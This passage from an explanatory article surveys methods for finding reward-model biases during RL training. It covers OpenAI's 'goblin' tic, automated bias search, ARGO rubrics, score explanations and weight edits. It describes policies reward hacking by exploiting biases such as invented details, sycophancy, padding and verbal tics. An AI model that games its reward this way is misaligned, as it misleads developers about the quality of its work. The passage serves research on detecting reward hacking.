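uplift = mean reward of responses with the word − mean reward of responses without it

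and average the result over the prompts. This takes only the responses and scores already in the log.

The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward. Outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the Nerdy reward was supposed to encourage. OpenAI doesn't report editing outputs and rescoring them, for example after replacing "goblin" with "bug", and doesn't say how much the word changed the score.

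The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. This may be partly because OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A search of such examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

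OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress them.

About four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. The comparison that identified the reward needed only outputs and scores from training, so it could have come much earlier, but at first nobody had a reason to compare outputs with and without goblins.

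OpenAI doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from a scalar or a generative reward model, and it doesn't mention reading any rationales. If there were rationales, they may have praised a goblin as a playful metaphor, and a reader would probably have agreed with each one because the reward was meant to encourage playfulness.

### Searching for biases automatically

A program could calculate the uplift for every word in a log, so nobody would have to suspect a particular word, such as "goblin", beforehand. However, if it tested 10,000 words with a 5% false-positive rate, it would flag about 500 that had no effect. It would also miss biases that aren't tied to a particular word, such as a preference for invented evidence.

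Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to suggest broader features. They measure how much the reward model likes a feature by

reward difference = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

A feature counts as a bias if this difference is positive and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The search has four steps:

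1. Several open language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores their responses.
2. A language model reads the responses and scores for a prompt and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring responses. Its instructions don't mention biases, because it might then just list well-known ones.
3. Another language model adds each feature to responses or removes it, changing as little else as possible. The reward model and the judge then assess both versions.
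4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, asks for variations on them, and returns to the third step.

The researchers retest the surviving features on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies so that the way one model rewrites text is less likely to explain the result. They also check the list by hand.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a scalar reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the model also scored an average of 92.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge substance when responses differ in style. The search still found 17 candidate biases in seven of the 20 topics, and ten of the biases held up on a final test set.

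The most surprising bias appeared in questions about political opinions, where the reward model favored responses with three spaces between words. The search reached it by way of two wrong guesses:

| Step | Feature | Reward difference | Judge prefers the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
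| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A chance typo in one of the sampled responses led to the discovery of this spacing bias. A person would have trouble finding it in any log, because web pages often display several spaces as one, and the explanations from a generative judge with the same bias are unlikely to give spacing as the reason.

The researchers found a more troubling bias using questions about plausible events that never happened. One candidate feature was an unsourced quotation attributed to a named official. They suspected a more general preference for invented details and tested for it. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the invented version only 15.6% of the time.

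A policy could easily learn to invent details, but it may never learn to use triple spaces, because it has to write them before it can be rewarded for them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that some of the biases they found may be too far from a policy's normal writing to matter, and they didn't train a policy to test this.

They also planted known biases to see whether the second step would propose them. It often did, even when random noise in the scores was much larger than the bias. It did best when a substantial share of the responses had the feature and a substantial share didn't, although the rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. This suggests that searching a training log would get easier as the run went on, since the policy makes a rewarded feature more common, but by then the policy has already begun to learn it.

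### Explanations written afterward

Another model can write explanations for a scalar reward model's scores. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to read a pair of scored responses and list features that might account for the difference in score. To check each feature, they had a language model add it to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first edit raised the score and the second lowered it. They then trained these small models to favor explanations that passed.

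On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed, depending on the reward model and the explainer. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, 35% to 38% passed. Even an irrelevant feature would pass about a quarter of the time if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score. The training helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed.

The same explanations correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases, so an explanation can predict the model's preference correctly and still misidentify its cause.

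These explanations may be more useful for suggesting possible errors. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six features that the model might wrongly favor, including padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details and precise-looking uncertainty ranges. They then retrained the model on examples in which the worse response had one of these features.

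Training on examples that targeted the known biases raised the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted examples had a larger advantage over ordinary data on JudgeBiasBench, where they raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%.

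### Reconstructing a rubric

Instead of looking for one bias at a time, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, try to describe everything a scalar reward model values. Their method at OpenAI, called ARGO, searches for a written rubric that makes a language-model judge choose the same responses as the reward model. It minimizes the average over many pairs of

KL( reward model's P(A beats B), judge's P(A beats B, given the rubric) )

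where KL measures how far the judge's probabilities are from the reward model's. If the reward model gives A a 90% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the KL is 0.23. If the judge gives it 85%, the KL is only 0.01.

ARGO is a form of reinforcement learning. At each step, a language model writes several rubrics, and the judge applies each one to the training pairs. A rubric scores higher the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. An update then makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring rubrics, and the system rewrites the model's prompt based on what worked in the last round.

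The researchers applied ARGO to two reward models for chat, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the ordinary users' model put relevance and concrete output, such as code or lists, ahead of accuracy. It described such output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also rewarded accepting the user's premise and sounding confident, and penalized refusing to guess. The experts' model seemed to give higher scores to direct answers and short refusals, and lower scores to false claims such as having sent an email. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, which may explain some of the contrast.

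ARGO also examined a reward model that compares the appearance of web pages. The resulting rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In the researchers' example, the reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though that page's buttons were broken. A developer who read this rubric before training would know to add a separate test of the buttons.

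ARGO's rubrics are only approximate, and it is better suited to finding broad priorities than rare quirks. For the ordinary users' model, the judge with the learned rubric agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. About a quarter of the reward model's preferences are therefore unexplained, and these may include the strangest ones. If creature words decided 1% of the pairs, adding them to the rubric would improve agreement by at most one percentage point, so ARGO could easily leave them out.

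Agreement also doesn't show that a criterion affects the score. If warm answers tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards warmth will match a reward model that rewards length. Sodhi and colleagues don't report testing their criteria by editing responses. They also leave open whether training a policy with an unwanted criterion removed from the rubric would remove the behavior it rewarded.

### Looking inside the reward model

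A developer who has the reward model's weights can examine how it calculates a score. The last step is simple:

score = w · h + b

Here h is a list of numbers that the model computes from the prompt and response, w is a fixed list of weights, and b is a constant. Each layer adds a term to h, so the developer can split the score into contributions from each layer.

This can be misleading, even though it looks like an exact explanation. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) checked whether the parts with the largest contributions also mattered most, by swapping each part's activity between the better and the worse response and measuring the change in score. The rankings by contribution and by change in score were somewhat opposed in one reward model (average rank correlation −0.26) and unrelated in another (−0.03). In one pair of responses, the last layers contributed most to the score, but swapping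 the first layers changed it most.

The test covered only one pair in each of three categories per model, but it shows that a breakdown of a score can be unfaithful in much the same way as a rationale. The breakdown takes about ten seconds per pair, and the swapping test takes about half an hour. Neither gives a reason in words.

Researchers have had more success with using a model's internals to repair biases they already know about. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, took the average h for long correct answers and for concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v that represents length. They removed this direction from h, which for a linear score has the same effect as changing the weights to

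new w = w − (w · v) v

In an older reward model based on DeBERTa, removing the direction for length reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer reward models, trained not to favor long answers, had the opposite problem and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The edit reduced this problem too. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressions of uncertainty together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

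All five reward models in the study favored an answer that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion on about 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) derives its directions from pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one. For the kinds of flaw targeted, editing the weights of eight reward models raised the share of pairs in which they preferred the good response by 21.1 percentage points. However, the method requires examples of the flaw to be collected first. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that methods that edit a reward model usually require the bias to be known in advance.

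*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a warning sign of reward hacking that developers can use without already knowing of a bias. In the compressed internal representation of its reward model, hacked responses lie much farther than normal ones from the responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. A developer could plot this distance during a run. A rise would show that the responses had become unusual, but not in what way. GPT-4 labeled the hacked responses, so the result applies only to hacking that GPT-4 could recognize.

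### The same errors with and without rationales

The methods that compare scores also work on generative reward models because they use only the verdicts, although the developer may have to score each response several times to average out random variation. The methods that examine a model's internals have counterparts for generative reward models too, since most of them come from research on ordinary language models. A developer who has rationales can therefore still use all the methods above, and the question is how much the rationales add to them.

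The table compares three errors: the misread doctor criterion from the fever example, a preference for long answers, and a verbal tic like the goblins. The entries are estimates based on the invented run and the studies so far, because nobody seems to have searched the same run both ways.

| Error | Log | What suggests the cause | Earliest likely discovery | Work needed | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
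| Doctor error | With rationales | "Met, the answer mentions a doctor" | First 50 steps | Reading about 170 rationales | Credits for which the judge invents a threshold |
| Doctor error | Scores only | More answers mention a doctor without saying when to see one | After step 100 | Comparing early and late answers | That the judge misread a criterion |
| Length bias | With rationales | Frequent praise for detail | Uncertain | Checking whether the detail is real | The whole bias, if no rationale hints at length |
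| Length bias | Scores only | Longer answers to the same prompt score higher | First steps | Counting words | Whether the extra words are useful |
| Verbal tic | With rationales | Repeated praise for one phrase or style | When the praise is common enough to stand out | Tagging and counting reasons | Words that the judge rewards without comment |
| Verbal tic | Scores only | A word spreads and scores higher | When the word is common enough to compare | Counting words in responses | Tics that take many different forms |

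Proving the cause requires the same edit-and-rescore test in every row, which takes about 120 scores in the fever example. Rationales don't reduce the number of scores or the need for the test.

Rationales help most with the doctor error, which a developer could probably have found by reading 170 of them from the first 50 steps. With scores alone, a matched comparison would show that answers containing "doctor" score higher, but the developer would expect this because good answers also tell patients when to see a doctor. To find the error, the developer would have to think of separating the good mentions from the bad ones, and might not do so until the bad ones had spread.

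Some of this advantage comes from the separate credits rather than the explanations. If the judge returned six credits and no text, the log would still show that it had credited "says when to see a doctor" for an answer that doesn't say so. This error would be visible in about 2.2% of the early records, slightly more than the share with a rationale that reveals it. Finding it would take longer, because the reader would have to check each credit against the answer instead of noticing a bad reason.

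A second judge can do some of that checking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used two judges to apply physicians' criteria to medical answers, one from the same model family as the training judge and the other DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For the untrained model, the related judge credited 27.5% of the criteria when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not. For three models trained with rubric rewards, the share was 44% to 46%. The increase is a clear warning that a developer can see without rationales, but the developer would still need to find out what the judge was getting wrong.

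Scores alone are probably more useful than rationales for finding the length bias. From the first training step, a program can compare the lengths and rewards of responses to the same prompt. Rationales may describe padding as useful detail, as in Tapwal and colleagues' tests, so a developer would still have to measure length to interpret that praise.

Counting words can show when a verbal tic spreads, but rationales might help to identify the tic in cases like the closing phrase that the detection agent mislabeled as length inflation. No study has measured how often judges mention the individual words that raise their scores.

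Writing rationales also takes compute throughout the run. At 200 tokens per rationale, the judge would write 16 million tokens for the 80,000 verdicts in the fever example, while a scalar reward model writes none. The automatic search for biases is expensive too, mainly because of the calls to the stronger judge, but a developer can run it once, before training, and could find a bias before the policy has learned anything from it. The search can't cover every response the policy will later write, so the developer would still need to look at the log during the run.

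Developers can't determine from either kind of log whether a feature should be rewarded. An edit can show that mentioning a goblin raises the score, but someone still has to decide that it shouldn't. OpenAI had already counted mentions of goblins in November, but no one was very worried about the number.
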